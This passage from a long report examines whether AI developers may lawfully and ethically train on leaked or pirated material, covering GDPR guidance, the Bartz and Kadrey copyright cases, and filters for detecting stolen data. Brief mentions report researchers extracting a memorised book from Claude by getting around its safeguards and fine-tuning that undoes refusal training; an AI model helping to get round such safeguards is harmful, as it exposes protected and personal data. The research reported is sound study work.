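Editors are named, and people they have wronged can complain to them, sue their newspapers or demand a correction. The panel thought that newsrooms should also explain a decision not to publish. A developer could appoint someone to make decisions about well-known leaks and publish the reasons. That person might decide, for example, whether the developer's search product may open the original law-firm files. A small team could handle dozens of famous leaks a year but couldn't review billions of pages, so anything it hadn't reviewed would need a default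 rule.

### Reporters who use AI on leaks

Journalists already combine software with this kind of human decision. Sewell Chan, then executive editor of Columbia Journalism Review, told the panel that leaks have grown from single documents to terabytes of data, which is more than anyone can read. For the Luanda Leaks, a 2020 investigation into the fortune of Isabel dos Santos, the daughter of Angola's former president, the news site Quartz built a machine-learning tool for ICIJ's reporters. When they gave it a useful document, it searched more than 700,000 files for similar ones. In 2024 The New York Times used language models to search transcripts of more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of an activist group that challenges election results. Reporters checked the passages the models found before using them.

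In these projects the software only suggested where to look. A reporter still decided whether a document was genuine, whether it mattered and whom to leave out, and the newspaper was responsible for the result. Errors were also less harmful, because a false match wasted a few minutes of a reporter's time, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake in public may accuse an innocent person.

This is good evidence for letting journalists upload leaked files or search them with a restricted tool. It doesn't support a developer putting the files into a general chatbot, since most users won't check what the chatbot finds.

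### Admitting the reports and excluding the documents

The obvious default is to apply Darnton's rule for scholars to AI systems, so that they could use journalism about a leak but not the leaked files. Models memorise repeated text better, so a model trained on news would tend to retain what many outlets reported about a minister and little about a client whom nobody mentioned.

However, the rule leaves AI systems exposed to journalists' mistakes. If several newspapers exaggerated what Podesta wrote, a model trained on their articles may repeat the exaggeration, and a retrieval system can't correct it without the emails. Appearing in a newspaper also doesn't show that something passed the public-interest test. The rule would allow both Podesta's risotto advice and Legum's private emails.

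The AI system would lack whatever reporters missed. Hundreds of stories can describe only a small part of 11.5 million documents. A mayor in a country with few investigative reporters could appear in the files without anybody writing about it, and the town's residents couldn't find out from the chatbot. When newsrooms hold a document back, as in 2024, the chatbot would lack it too, even if critics of that decision, such as Eisinger, were right. These gaps are the rule's biggest drawback for citizens. A restricted search tool would partly remedy this, because reporters could use it to find and publish what the first newsrooms overlooked. Their articles would then reach the chatbot in the ordinary way.

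The rule also needs to define a report, as Twitter discovered. The New York Post's article and the Times's articles with excerpts from the Pentagon Papers were all journalism that contained source material. The most workable definition counts documents as part of a report when an identifiable news organisation has selected and published them itself, and excludes collections posted by the hackers or an anonymous account. This resembles Twitter's revised policy, which depended on who was sharing the material.

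That definition would admit the New York Post's emails and the Steele dossier, so the developer would still have to remove phone numbers and keep warnings attached. The developer would also have to decide which publishers count as news organisations. A rule that recognised only large newspapers would exclude Klippenstein, who works alone and published the Vance report without redactions, but it would also have left readers with no account of what the report said. A developer could admit his article and mask the addresses and the Social Security number, roughly as a careful editor would have done before publishing it.

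## Whether an unlawful source makes later use unlawful

Masking an address in a leaked report makes the report safer to use, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may lawfully hold it. Neither European nor American law has a general rule that everything made from stolen material is itself unlawful. Most of the relevant laws apply to a particular act, such as copying a book, processing someone's data or publishing a picture.

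An AI developer acquires a file, trains a model on copies of it, distributes or runs the model, which may have memorised parts of the file, and gives users answers that may repeat those parts. Depending on the law and the country, acquiring the file unlawfully can make all, some or none of the later acts unlawful.

### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for almost anything it does with information about an identifiable person. The clinic's records are still protected after a hacker posts them. Article 9 also forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the clinic's patients published nothing. A developer that collects the records therefore probably breaks the law itself, whatever the hacker did.

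The consequences for a model trained on such data are harder to determine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed them in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, according to *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. It sets out three scenarios for a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

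If the model retains some of the patients' data and its developer runs it as a chatbot, regulators should decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the chatbot, partly by asking whether training and deployment have separate purposes. If the developer relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for running the chatbot, the earlier breach counts against that basis.

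A hospital that licenses the same model can't assume that another party's wrongdoing won't affect it, so it has to make its own checks. According to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Board recommends looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach.

The remaining scenario is the most favourable to developers. If the developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the unlawful training should not affect whether later use is lawful. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that this holds whichever company runs the model. The GDPR still applies to any personal information that users later type into the chatbot.

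The answer then depends on what counts as anonymous. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) explains that regulators have to assess each model. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of ordinary queries producing such data are both insignificant, taking account of every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board rejected the general rule that large language models don't store personal data, which Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued for in July 2024.

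That test is hard for a large model to meet. The low average rates that Luo and colleagues found don't help a patient whose diagnosis the model did memorise. Refusal training may not be enough either, because Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo it.

A developer that passed the test would have broken the law by training on the clinic's records, yet could lawfully sell the resulting model. It could still face penalties for the training. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some or all of the dataset, and retraining. The Board also mentions erasing the model itself where proportionate.

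The opinion has important gaps for leaked data because it doesn't analyse the special rules for health data and other sensitive categories, and its scenarios cover a breach by the developer but not by whoever first stole the data. The theft matters mainly when regulators weigh the developer's interests against the patients' interests and reasonable expectations. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that developers who scrape the web can improve their position by not collecting certain categories of data.

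A later German decision shows how much depends on who published the data. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The clinic's patients had neither option. The decision came in urgent proceedings, where courts examine a case less fully.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI and add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets despite efforts to avoid it. A developer that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching anyone else. This would make a version of the fourth position law, as a fallback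 for developers that had first tried exclusion. It would not clearly help a developer that had collected the clinic's records on purpose.

### Anthropic's pirated library

American judges have considered unlawful sources mainly in cases about books. The most detailed ruling is *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from shadow libraries. It took the Books3 collection in early 2021, at least five million files from Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Although it kept the pirated files, it later became uneasy about training on them "for legal reasons" and bought millions of printed books, which its contractors cut up and scanned.

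Anthropic argued fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on its market. Judge William Alsup applied these factors separately to the training copies, the scans and the pirated library.

Alsup held that training was fair use. Anthropic had used the books to work out statistical relationships between pieces of text so that Claude could write something new, and the authors didn't allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. They did argue that training Claude would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books.

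The scans were lawful too, because Anthropic had bought each printed copy and destroyed it once the digital version existed.

Alsup treated building the pirated library as a separate use from training, and he found that every fair-use factor counted against it. Anthropic had meant to keep the files "forever", including books it had decided never to train on, and the downloads replaced purchases "copy for copy". Buying a book later didn't excuse the earlier download, though it might reduce the damages.

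So the unlawfulness of the downloaded files didn't extend to the training copies made from them or to the finished model, even though Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the model had memorised the books almost word for word. He didn't rule on infringing answers, which he said would be a different case. The evidence before him showed that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from users. Ahmed and colleagues have since extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by getting around its safeguards, so another court might see different evidence.

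Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer used the copy immediately and then discarded it. He didn't need to decide the point, because Anthropic had kept its copies. If he is right, a developer can infringe by downloading a book and still train on it lawfully.

His reasoning doesn't apply straightforwardly to leaks. He stressed that the authors' books were for sale, unlike a training manual in an earlier case, which critics had quoted but only trainees could get, under confidentiality agreements. Like the manual, the law-firm files can't be bought by the public. He also distinguished Anthropic's bulk downloads from search engines' incidental copying of pirated images while indexing the whole web. A crawler that picks up one reposted chapter seems closer to the search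 engines.

### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library, but Anthropic settled. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of the books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026. The official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, said the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, should go out in the week of November 23, and the rest after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Two law firms have appealed because they were excluded from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

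The risk of going to trial explains the size of the sum. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim statutory damages without proving a loss, normally between $750 and $30,000 a work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, a jury could have awarded between $361.5 million and, in theory, $72.3 billion.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. It didn't have to destroy any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, doesn't release claims about Claude's outputs, and sets no precedent.

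### One use or two

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court disagreed with part of it in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria held that the downloading had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, which was training, and that it was transformative because the training was.

Chhabria thought the source could matter in principle. If Meta's downloads had helped sustain the pirate libraries, that would have counted against Meta, but the authors had offered no evidence of this. His reasoning is close to the ethical argument from incentives.

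He was much more worried than Alsup about market harm. He thought a model that lets one person produce endless competing books was nothing like a class of schoolchildren. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he ruled for Meta because the authors needed to win decisively on market harm and the record contained no evidence of it. In *AI Copyright*, the law professor Contreras (2026) summarises the outcome as a finding that training is usually not fair use, and says Meta won because of poor lawyering.

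The disagreement about sources would matter most for a developer that downloaded the novel, trained on it immediately and deleted the file. Under Chhabria's approach, the download is excused if the training is. Alsup would probably have held the download unlawful. His view seems better suited to books that are on sale, because the developer could have trained the same model on a bought copy. Chhabria's approach makes more sense for material that nobody sells, because prohibiting the download would rule out the later use altogether.

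The case against Meta is not over. The authors also say that Meta distributed their books by uploading them to other BitTorrent users. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, reports that Meta calls any uploading "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because torrents were more efficient and, for Anna's Archive, the only way to get the files in bulk. This argument stretches Chhabria's reasoning a long way, because training requires the developer to have a copy but not to distribute copies to others.

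There is little evidence about how Meta decided to download and use shadow-library collections. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises testimony that Meta had no BitTorrent policy until 2025, that it has no record of who approved the use of LibGen, and that one engineer directly downloaded about seven million LibGen files in 2023. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the collections, and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it had since deleted.

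The disputes involve films as well as books. Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that a California judge let a studio pursue its claim that Meta downloaded its films to train generative models.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to its legal database, Westlaw, to build a legal search tool. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) describes how Thomson Reuters refused, so Ross bought question-and-answer memos that another company had made from Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise the legal points in judgments. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that in September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright.

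Buying the memos from someone else didn't protect Ross. But the case offers limited guidance on shadow libraries, because Ross used the material to compete directly with its owner. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* notes that the court described it in those words. Ross's tool also retrieved existing judgments instead of writing new text, and Alsup had relied on that difference when he distinguished the lower court's decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) makes a more basic objection to the ruling, that the court was wrong about whether headnotes qualify for copyright.

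A New York court may soon rule more directly on sources in the lawsuits against OpenAI, which have reached the stage where each side asks the judge to decide without a trial. In a brief supporting the copyright owners, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Alsup gave bad faith no weight in his fair use analysis, though he said it would matter for damages. If the New York judge accepts the Alliance's argument, an employee's knowledge of where a file came from could affect whether the training itself was lawful.

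### European copyright and the code of practice

The EU has no general fair use defence. Instead, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Hamburg applied such an exception to a dataset made by the non-profit LAION.

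The lawful-access condition makes the source matter at the training stage, where neither Alsup nor Chhabria treated it as decisive. A developer can hardly claim lawful access to a novel it took from a pirate site. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014, in *ACI Adam*, that the separate exception for private copying doesn't cover copies from unlawful sources, and data mining is unlikely to get more generous treatment. The answer is less certain for a pirated chapter on an ordinary-looking web page, because the directive treats content freely available online as lawfully accessible and a crawler can't tell who had permission to post it.

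European courts have also considered whether finished models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI, finding that song lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models", as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On that view, copying a model that has memorised a novel is unlawful even if the developer bought the book. The High Court in London ruled differently the same month in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that an image model that stores no copies of its training pictures is not an "infringing copy" under British law. The two rulings are partly consistent, because the Munich court had evidence of memorisation, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model stored none of the pictures.

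The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what this involves. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls and other technical protections when crawling. They also promise not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The code provides for a public EU website that links to the official lists of these sites.

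This is the closest European AI regulation comes to excluding material by source, and it is narrow. It covers a notorious pirate library once an authority has listed it, but not a new mirror of that library or a leaked manuscript on a blog. It also applies only to crawling. An earlier draft asked developers to check datasets compiled by others, but the final version dropped this, so a developer that receives the novel in a ready-made collection has to look to copyright law itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

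### Secrets, stolen data and intimate images

An unlawful source can make later use of a trade secret unlawful, including its use in a product. Under a 2016 EU directive, a company acts unlawfully if it uses a secret that it knows, or ought to know, came from someone who obtained or disclosed it unlawfully. The directive also covers goods that benefit significantly from such a secret. A model built to undercut a manufacturer by using the manufacturer's stolen price list might qualify, although it isn't clear whether a model counts as "goods". American law also applies to people who have reason to know that someone obtained a secret by improper means.

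However, information stops being a trade secret once it is widely known. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned a ban on publishing code that unlocked DVDs, partly because the code had spread so widely online. A thief who posts a secret can therefore end the owner's protection against everyone else, whereas under contextual integrity a leak would not end the protection of patients' information. The EU directive also has an exception for revealing misconduct in the public interest, which could cover the use of the law-firm files.

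American officials say a leaked cable stays classified, and that claim has some legal backing even for people outside government. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass on national defence information without authority, and it contains no exception for publishers or for documents already online. Prosecutors have rarely tested how far the Act reaches. WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose such information, but he had dealt directly with the leaker, unlike a developer whose crawler copied the cables years later.

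Section 202d of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to acquire or pass on data that someone else obtained through a crime, if the aim is to enrich oneself or another person or to harm someone. The maximum sentence is three years. The section applies only to data that isn't generally accessible, so a developer who bought a password dump from a private seller could commit the offence, while one who copied it from an open forum probably would not.

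The section exempts acts that serve only to carry out lawful official or professional duties. It lists officials who use the data in tax or criminal cases, and journalists who receive, analyse or publish it. The exemption protects a tax office that buys leaked bank records and a newspaper that reports on them. AI developers aren't listed, and a company building a product to sell would struggle to show that it was only doing its professional duty.

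*Intimate images.* The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a real or realistic computer-generated intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent. Prosecutors must also prove, among other things, that publication caused or was meant to cause harm and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

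The Act covers publication and does not address training. A platform could delete a picture within the deadline after a crawler had already copied it, and the person shown would have no clear way under the Act to get it removed from the training data. A chatbot that generates images privately for each user may also fall outside the removal duty, since it doesn't mainly host what users post. US and EU law generally prohibit possession itself only for images of child sexual abuse, so a developer that collects them breaks the law whether or not its model ever produces anything.

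### Destroying copies and models

A ruling that a developer acted unlawfully may change little if the developer can pay and carry on. Money compensates a novelist reasonably well, because a book has a price. The GDPR also entitles people to compensation, but a patient whose records were hacked would have to show that the developer's breach caused her damage, separate from any the hacker caused.

Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies under both American and EU copyright law. Whether they can order the destruction of a model depends on whether it contains a copy, an issue on which courts in Munich and London disagreed. Lemley and Cooper describe models as sets of probabilities, which makes the answer less obvious than it is for a file on a disk. A judge might also hesitate to destroy a model trained on trillions of tokens over one novel, particularly if the developer could block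 the memorised passages.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further in cases about personal data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

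These orders took away what the companies had gained, in line with the argument from benefit, whether or not anyone could recover a photo from the models. In that respect they were stricter than the EU scenario in which anonymisation frees a model for later use. But both companies had collected the data from their own users and agreed to the orders in settlements, and their models were small compared with a general-purpose chatbot. It would be a large step for the FTC to demand that a developer delete a chatbot because its crawler had picked up the clinic's records from a forum, and the developer could argue that it had deceived nobody.

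### The five test cases

The table gives the most likely legal position for a developer that found the material online and took no part in obtaining or leaking it unlawfully. Courts have decided few of these questions directly.

| Test case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic records | Collecting and training on them is probably unlawful. Later use of the model may be lawful if the model is truly anonymous. | No general federal law forbids training. Revealing a diagnosis could lead to a privacy claim, and the FTC could act against unfair or deceptive conduct. |
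| Law-firm files | The GDPR protects officials too. Exemptions for journalism help reporters more clearly than developers. | The First Amendment probably protects answers about official misconduct, following *Bartnicki*. Copyright in the documents still applies. |
| Password dump | Email addresses are personal data, but a narrow security use may have a legal basis. Buying a private dump could be a crime in Germany. | Trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud is a crime. Defensive research carries much less risk. |
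| Intimate image | The GDPR applies to training and outputs. A 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. | Publishing it can be a federal crime, and platforms must remove it on request. The Take It Down Act doesn't cover training. |
| Pirated novel | Training on a copy from a pirate site probably falls outside the data-mining exception. A memorised copy may infringe separately. | Keeping a pirated library infringes, according to *Bartz*. Two judges have found training to be fair use, and uploading remains in dispute. |

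The ethical case for exclusion was strongest for the intimate image and the clinic's records and relatively weak for the novel, but American law protects these victims in nearly the opposite order. The novelist has a federal copyright claim worth up to $150,000, while the main federal health privacy law binds clinics, insurers and their contractors and doesn't apply to a developer who finds the records on a forum. Copyright doesn't protect everyone shown in an intimate image, because it belongs to whoever took the picture, who may be the former partner who posted it.

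European law is closer to the ethical arguments about patients, but it can protect powerful people too much. The GDPR has no simple exception for evidence of wrongdoing, and a developer that copies the law-firm files along with everything else would struggle to claim that it was doing journalism. A chatbot that told citizens about a minister's hidden account could therefore be on weaker legal ground than the newspaper it was quoting, even though the case for informing the public is the same.

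## Whether such material can be found and removed

Someone has to find stolen data before a developer can obey a court order to delete it or keep a promise never to use it. In a collection of billions of documents, software has to do most of the searching.

### How much there is

Nobody has measured how much AI training data was obtained illicitly. The closest figures come from searches of public datasets for particular kinds of sensitive material.

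The largest search looked for credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in to other services. Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data (Ayrey 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). It scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to personal data on 3.7 per cent of the world's population, by the company's estimate.

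Truffle sells such scanning, so it benefits if the problem looks large, though a working password is hard to dispute. Most of the credentials leaked by accident rather than through hacking. Programmers left them in published code or pasted them into chatbots, and other people's crawlers collected them. The count is therefore little help in estimating how many stolen databases are in training data.

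It does show how far a leak can spread. Forty-four per cent of the working credentials were in more than one dataset. Somebody pasted one key into a ChatGPT conversation, a public collection of chat logs included the conversation, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check it. But an earlier Truffle scan covered Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. Tech.co's *Amazon and MailChimp Login Details Found in AI Training Data* reports that the scan found 11,908 working credentials, 63 per cent of them on more than one page.

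Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and Social Security numbers in a random sample of one in a thousand images. From the sample, they estimated that the full set contains at least 100 million faces that the dataset's automatic blurring had missed, and at least 136,000 CVs of people with a public online presence. Many of the people whose CVs were included probably posted them while looking for work.

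Even searching for such material takes a lot of computing power. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) notes that a 2021 audit of Common Crawl covered only 1 per cent of the files because the researchers lacked the hardware for more.

### Known sites and known files

The easiest method is to give the crawler a list of websites to skip. OpenAI does this, then removes duplicates, because models memorise repeated text more readily, and then masks personal details.

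A blocklist works well against a pirate library or a forum for trading stolen databases, but it misses whatever people repost elsewhere. Of the 168 CVs that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 134 came from three large image-hosting domains, and a developer that blocked those domains would also lose a vast number of ordinary pictures. Blocklists also go out of date. Public catalogues of breaches help a little, but their entries record that a breach happened, not where the copies are. Have I Been Pwned's *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach*, for example, records the exposure of 56.3 million accounts.

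If the developer has a copy of the leaked file, it can search for the text itself. It doesn't need to keep the file in readable form. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a tool for checking whether a text was in a training collection, and a developer could use the same technique to check new documents against a known leak:

1. Cut the leaked text into consecutive blocks of 50 characters.
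2. Convert each block into a hash, a number from which the text is hard to recover, and record it in a compact table.
3. Slide a 50-character window along each new document, one character at a time, and look up every window in the table.
4. Treat a run of matches 50 characters apart as a copied passage.

Any exact copy of at least 99 characters must contain one complete block, so the method will always detect it. About 1 in 1,000 lookups gives a false match, but a long run of false matches is very unlikely. The table for a collection of about 890 gigabytes took up only 27 gigabytes.

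The method misses copies whose wording has changed, such as translations, paraphrases and scans that software has misread. It also catches documents the developer may want to keep, such as a newspaper article that quotes two sentences of a leaked memo, so someone has to decide how long a match must be to justify removal. If a government later declassifies a leaked cable, the official copy will match too.

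Pictures need a different kind of fingerprint, one that survives resizing and small edits. StopNCII, a free service for adults, lets people create fingerprints of their intimate images on their own devices and shares only the fingerprints with participating platforms. An AI developer could check its image data against such fingerprints, but this can't help a woman who doesn't know that a former partner has posted her picture.

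### Detecting sensitive details

A developer who doesn't know where a leak was posted and has no copy of it has to judge each document by its content. The simplest tools look for patterns. A payment card number, for example, has a length within a fixed range and a final digit calculated from the others, and an email address has an @ sign. The tools replace every matching string with a placeholder.

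Pattern matching is fast but can miss personal data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the web collection FineWeb-2, whose processing anonymises email addresses and public IP addresses but may leave names and phone numbers. People who want those removed have to fill in a form, so they must first know that their details are in the data.

Pattern matching also produces false alarms. Hong and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio, which combines pattern matching with software that recognises names, and found that it flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so they had to check the results by hand. Truffle could avoid this problem by trying each credential, but a diagnosis can't be tested in a similar way and has no fixed pattern to search for.

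Newer tools learn from examples. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model is free and small enough to run on a laptop, and it uses the words on both sides of each token to decide whether the token is personal. Its eight categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

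Precision and recall measure how well a filter like this works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are personal details, and recall is the share of personal details that the filter flags. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), reports the company's own tests.

| Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal data in six languages | 94% | 98% |
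| Passwords and keys in program code | 75% | 97% |
| Invented medical and legal questions | 41% | 80% |
| The same questions, after extra training on a tenth of the training examples | 96% | 96% |
| Personal details with no surrounding clues | 82% | 58% |

The 41 per cent figure is partly due to the test, which counted only the questioner's own details as personal. The last row matters more for leaks, because the filter caught only 36 per cent of passwords and other secrets when they appeared without a clue such as "my password is". It might therefore miss much of a bare list of stolen ones.

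Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the tool independently on 32 datasets, using a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The filter scored 0.86 on one set of invented personal data, but only about 0.46 on medical questions and 0.45 on legal ones. It scored below 0.05 on names in Ukrainian and Persian text, whereas it had scored close to 0.9 in OpenAI's tests on invented Russian and Arabic sentences. Some of the gap probably arose because Uppala used encyclopedia-style text, which names many public figures, and the filter is designed to leave those names in. But it averaged 0.21 on similar text in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so it does seem to be worse at some scripts. It may therefore miss more personal data in records leaked from a clinic in Kyiv than in records from one in Chicago.

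A filter with high recall can still leave a patient's name in the data. Suppose the name appears ten times in her file and the filter has a 98 per cent chance of catching each mention. If the misses are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one mention survives. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that removing some personal details can make a model memorise those that remain.

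None of the eight categories that OpenAI's Privacy Filter detects covers illness or sexuality. The filter leaves a diagnosis in the text but removes the patient's name. This is usually enough to hide her identity, but a rare disease combined with her job and a small town may still identify her. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

### Telling a leaked document from a published one

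A detector that uses only a document's text cannot always identify leaked material. If a company publishes one memo on its website and an employee leaks another written on the same day in the same style, the detector cannot distinguish the leaked memo from the published one.

The main obstacle to excluding data by origin is that its content often doesn't show where it came from. A detector that looks for sensitive text would flag a cancer patient's lawful blog and miss a manufacturer's stolen price list. Hong and colleagues often couldn't tell whether identity documents on image-hosting sites came from a data breach or from their owners. They traced one picture showing a person's Social Security number to a social media account in that person's name, but the copy in the CommonPool dataset came from another site.

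Good provenance records would let developers identify leaked or illicitly obtained material. The records would need to show who first published each item, when, and with what right. A crawler's log doesn't go back that far, and researchers have trouble reconstructing the history afterwards. When Hong and colleagues looked up 168 CVs in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, they found records for only 70.

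Provenance records are more useful for showing that a document was obtained lawfully than for showing that it was stolen. A developer can keep a contract with a news agency or a receipt for a book. It could use only documents with such proof, but this would exclude most of the open web, which has no such records, along with nearly every leak.

A less drastic rule would require proof only for risky kinds of material, such as patient records, identity documents, sexual images and complete books. A content detector would pick out the documents that need checking, and each would be kept or removed depending on its source. For example, a case report would be kept if it came from a medical journal but removed if the same page came from an anonymous forum. This seems the best use of both methods, because the detector would not have to judge where a document came from, and the source check would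 not have to identify risky content.

### A worked example

Illicit documents are probably rare, and this makes even an accurate filter wasteful. The numbers in this example are invented.

A hypothetical developer has one billion documents, of which 100,000, or one in 10,000, are illicit. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the illicit documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
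|---|---|---|
| Illicit documents | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Lawful documents | 9,999,000 | 989,901,000 |

The developer removes about 10.1 million documents, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are illicit. For half of the removals to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in every 10,500 lawful documents.

A developer may be able to spare 1 per cent of its data, but the errors would be most common in text that resembles a leak, such as patients' memoirs, court judgments and investigative journalism. People couldn't check them all either, because at a minute per document it would take about 84 people working full time for a year.

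A second check can greatly reduce wrongful removals. If another filter with the same accuracy examined only the flagged documents, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 47 per cent of the documents removed would be illicit. The developer would still catch 90 per cent of the illicit documents. However, two filters that both read the text will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should check something else, such as where the document came from.

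### Filtering by subject

Filtering works much better when the target is a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their software first searched for listed keywords, and more than 91 per cent of documents contained too few to need further checks. In one version, the researchers removed all the remaining documents from pretraining. In a milder version, they used a classifier to keep some harmless ones for the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

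The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test of the removed knowledge that didn't list answer choices, and about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant science.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier had 98 per cent recall but only 44 per cent precision, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues could accept this because they were willing to lose some ordinary biology material.

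Filters can also remove passages rather than whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did with medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. They predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. A developer could use the same approach to cut two leaked lines from a long article and keep the rest.

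These successes don't transfer easily to leaks, because leaked documents can be about anything and so lack the distinctive vocabulary that biology has. Even a few missed documents can also make filtering much less effective, as Shilov and colleagues found when they tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on stories in two languages. They propose a training method that steers the unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the model, which the developer then deletes. Knowledge from text the filter missed tends to end up there too. They tested the method on models with at most 254 million weights, and it depends on the unwanted texts having something in common, which a mix of leaked memos, price lists and emails may not have.

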